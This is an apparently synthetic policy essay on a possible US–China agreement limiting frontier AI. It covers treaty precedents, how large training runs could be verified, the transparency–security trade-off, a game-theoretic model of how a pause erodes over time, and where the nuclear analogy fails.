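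| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity overall | 1,710 American missile launchers to 2,358 Soviet ones |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rough parity overall, but more Soviet missiles of the banned kind | None for either side |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five countries had tested nuclear weapons | Those five could keep them; the other members could not build any |

SALT I and the INF Treaty broadly support the claim about parity, though parity did not mean equal numbers or equal sacrifices. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports it only in part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But most signatories were nowhere near parity with either superpower.

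The Washington treaty contradicts the stronger claim. It limited Japan's shipbuilding, and it made the United States give up thirteen of the fifteen capital ships it was building, at a time when it could have outbuilt every other country. The treaty is also the best precedent for the hawks, since Japan signed partly because it could not have kept even the ratio the treaty allowed if there had been an open race. The INF Treaty also supports the hawks' case if the Soviets gave up their missiles because the Americans had deployed their own.

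But governments that were behind also refused offers that would have kept them behind, including Churchill's naval holiday, the Baruch Plan and Johnson's missile freeze. Hatz draws the lesson for AI from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

At the Washington Naval Conference in 1921, nearly half of the warship tonnage the Americans proposed scrapping was their own. Their lead helped secure a deal because they were willing to give some of it up. A two-year lead in AI might help in the same way if China believed the United States would trade it for a deal. If the United States meant to keep the whole lead, the history gives little reason to expect China to sign.

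Waiting also has risks. If parity brings about treaties, extending the lead postpones them. And if superintelligence would be decisive, a country that sees itself falling further behind has more reason to sabotage the leader. Hatz describes one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that would rely on the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from trying to dominate, but it could also start a war.

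### How to check a training run

A limit on frontier AI would probably begin with training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. These data centres are hard to hide, but telling what their chips are doing is much harder than finding them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that each country uses its declared computing power as it says, and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing power.

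Both jobs start with counting chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales with the chips in declared data centres and look for any missing. Satellites and spies could search for undeclared sites. The chip count resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material and has the same weakness, because an audit of what a country declares could miss a secret store.

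Chips in a declared data centre could keep records of their work. Inspectors could repeat a small part of a declared training run on computers both sides trusted and check whether they got the same result. Power meters would help show whether the data centre had also done undeclared computing.

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, a total of 10 million chip-days. If inspectors can account for the work only to within 5 per cent, they could miss 500,000 chip-days, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale, so a small accounting error at a very large data centre could hide a run of that size.

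They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips record their own activity | Some versions are common, but a determined state could get round them |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new analysis; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
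| Sensors | Estimate total computing from things like power use | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use agents, hacking and intercepted signals | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

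Baker and colleagues proposed a plausible answer to every difficulty they found. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, so for now a government would have to rely mostly on people. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 66 per cent. But they would not be fully independent, because a security service that frightened staff out of reporting a violation would also coach them for their interviews.

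People can also be slow to come forward. Thousands of people worked on the secret Soviet germ programme, yet its Biopreparat organisation had existed for about sixteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. A training run can be over in a few months, so whistleblowers would be more useful against a programme of many runs than against a single one.

AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, draws on past treaties to suggest that a larger number of less intrusive checks is more feasible for AI than comprehensive inspections. Such checks would suit a rule requiring countries to announce their large training runs better than they would suit a complete ban, because a single missed run does less damage when runs are legal.

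### How the trade-off comes back

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size before it began. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep building without being taken by surprise.

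Even monitoring how a data centre uses its chips could reveal a lot, because the same centre may serve paying customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An observer could learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, where it runs short and which sites matter to its armed forces. The transparency–security trade-off therefore applies here too, and it extends to commercial secrets, since a company could reveal how it trains its models.

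Better sensors should ease the trade-off, but Daley thinks AI could also make it worse. Software that finds a hidden training run can also combine ordinary compliance records with satellite photographs, job advertisements and shipping data to work out what a rival is planning. The records will still exist when the software improves, so a government has to worry about what a future AI might find in them.

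He describes how this could turn into a loop. A government that fears spying shows the inspectors less, so they become less certain. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which worsen the fear of spying. The 1963 quarrel over three or seven inspections was partly similar, since no scientist could say how much doubt a government ought to accept.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A verification system should separate the answer to whether a country complied from everything else it collects, and let that country see what the inspectors kept. The X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile factory, which took a narrow image of one missile stage, worked roughly like this. But researchers have tested ways of reducing leaks of other information only on a few limited tasks, and nobody knows whether they would work against a hostile intelligence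 service.

The bargain also depends on whether the leading country expects to keep its lead. A government that thinks its lead will be temporary may value a warning about its rival's progress, but one that expects to win for good has little reason to give up the advantage of surprise. If Washington gets its two-year lead, it could become the side that refuses to be monitored.

### A limit that wears away

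In AI, the time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while both sides keep their promises. Gan studies a pause in which the United States and China, or any leader and follower, stop improving their models but keep buying chips. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much computing power. Each year of the pause therefore doubles the speed at which a country could do research if it broke the agreement.

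If a follower six months behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, although neither side had improved its models in the meantime. The leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

Let w be the window in months and m the average rate at which monitoring exposes cheating, in findings per month. Write C for the value of mutual restraint, T for a successful secret advance and R for an open race. The chance that a cheat stays hidden through the whole window is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

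C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T,

which comes down to

m ≥ (1/w) ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

With Gan's values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, the right-hand side is 0.383/w, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. But monitoring costs money, and in Gan's example each unit of m costs a country 27. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month.

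| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings per month needed | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last at least 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, it would last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

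Gan makes clear that these results come from an invented example and are not forecasts. Some of the assumptions also favour the agreement. The cost of monitoring includes the resources used but not the secrets lost, which are the main problem in Daley's account. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A rational government might decide not to risk cheating, but a defence ministry would find those odds hard to accept.

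Other assumptions make the agreement look weaker than it might be. The window matters only if passing the leader briefly is useful in itself. In the example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after the pause ended. The two countries could also slow AI development by limiting the growth of their computing power. That would be a much bigger sacrifice, since they use the same chips to serve ordinary customers.

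The danger that makes both sides want an agreement can also make it harder to enforce. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind his model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear a response. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This is a problem for *The Manhattan Trap* too.

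The model also complicates the argument about parity. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Unless monitoring became cheaper, the leader would then need a head start of at least 11.6 months for an agreement to begin. That supports the hawks' case, but a bigger lead can also shorten the agreement. If the leader expects to have 60 per cent of the power after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Parity may therefore help the two sides sign an agreement while making it harder for them to keep.

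### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Much of this thinking comes from nuclear history. Hatz reviews 43 works that look to that history for lessons about AI. She thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy is more critical of the comparison, and calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability whose inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy, are what countries compete over.

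This is a good objection to a treaty that counted models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to a treaty that counted chips, because chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the best ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 also focused on a bomb's materials, for similar reasons. The critics have a stronger argument about civilian value. When the United States scrapped its battleships, nobody outside the navy and the shipyards lost much. A strict limit on AI could seriously harm hospitals, laboratories and businesses, and they would object. Limiting only the largest training runs would harm them less, but those runs also produce the best civilian models.

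Frontier AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that private companies are building it. Governments built the bomb and could decide among themselves what to do with it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that frontier AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A treaty would bind governments, which would then have to pass laws and enforce them on their companies. The chemical weapons treaty, which covers a large private industry, shows that this is possible. But most chemical companies had no interest in making nerve gas, whereas an AI treaty would limit the AI companies' main business.

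AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests, and Daley regards this as proof that rivals can do the technical work before they agree on a treaty. But he thinks two decades is too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing that companies, chip makers and scientists could begin without a formal agreement.

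The hardest difference to deal with may be that software improves invisibly. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium however clever its designer is, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material should worry them, but the computing needed for a dangerous AI can fall. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a legal run could produce a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the treaty began. Developers can also get new abilities out of an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem, with no new training run to declare.

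Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would be harder if methods became more efficient or training were spread across many smaller sites. Diplomats could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would have to know how fast the software was improving. The companies that know this best have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.
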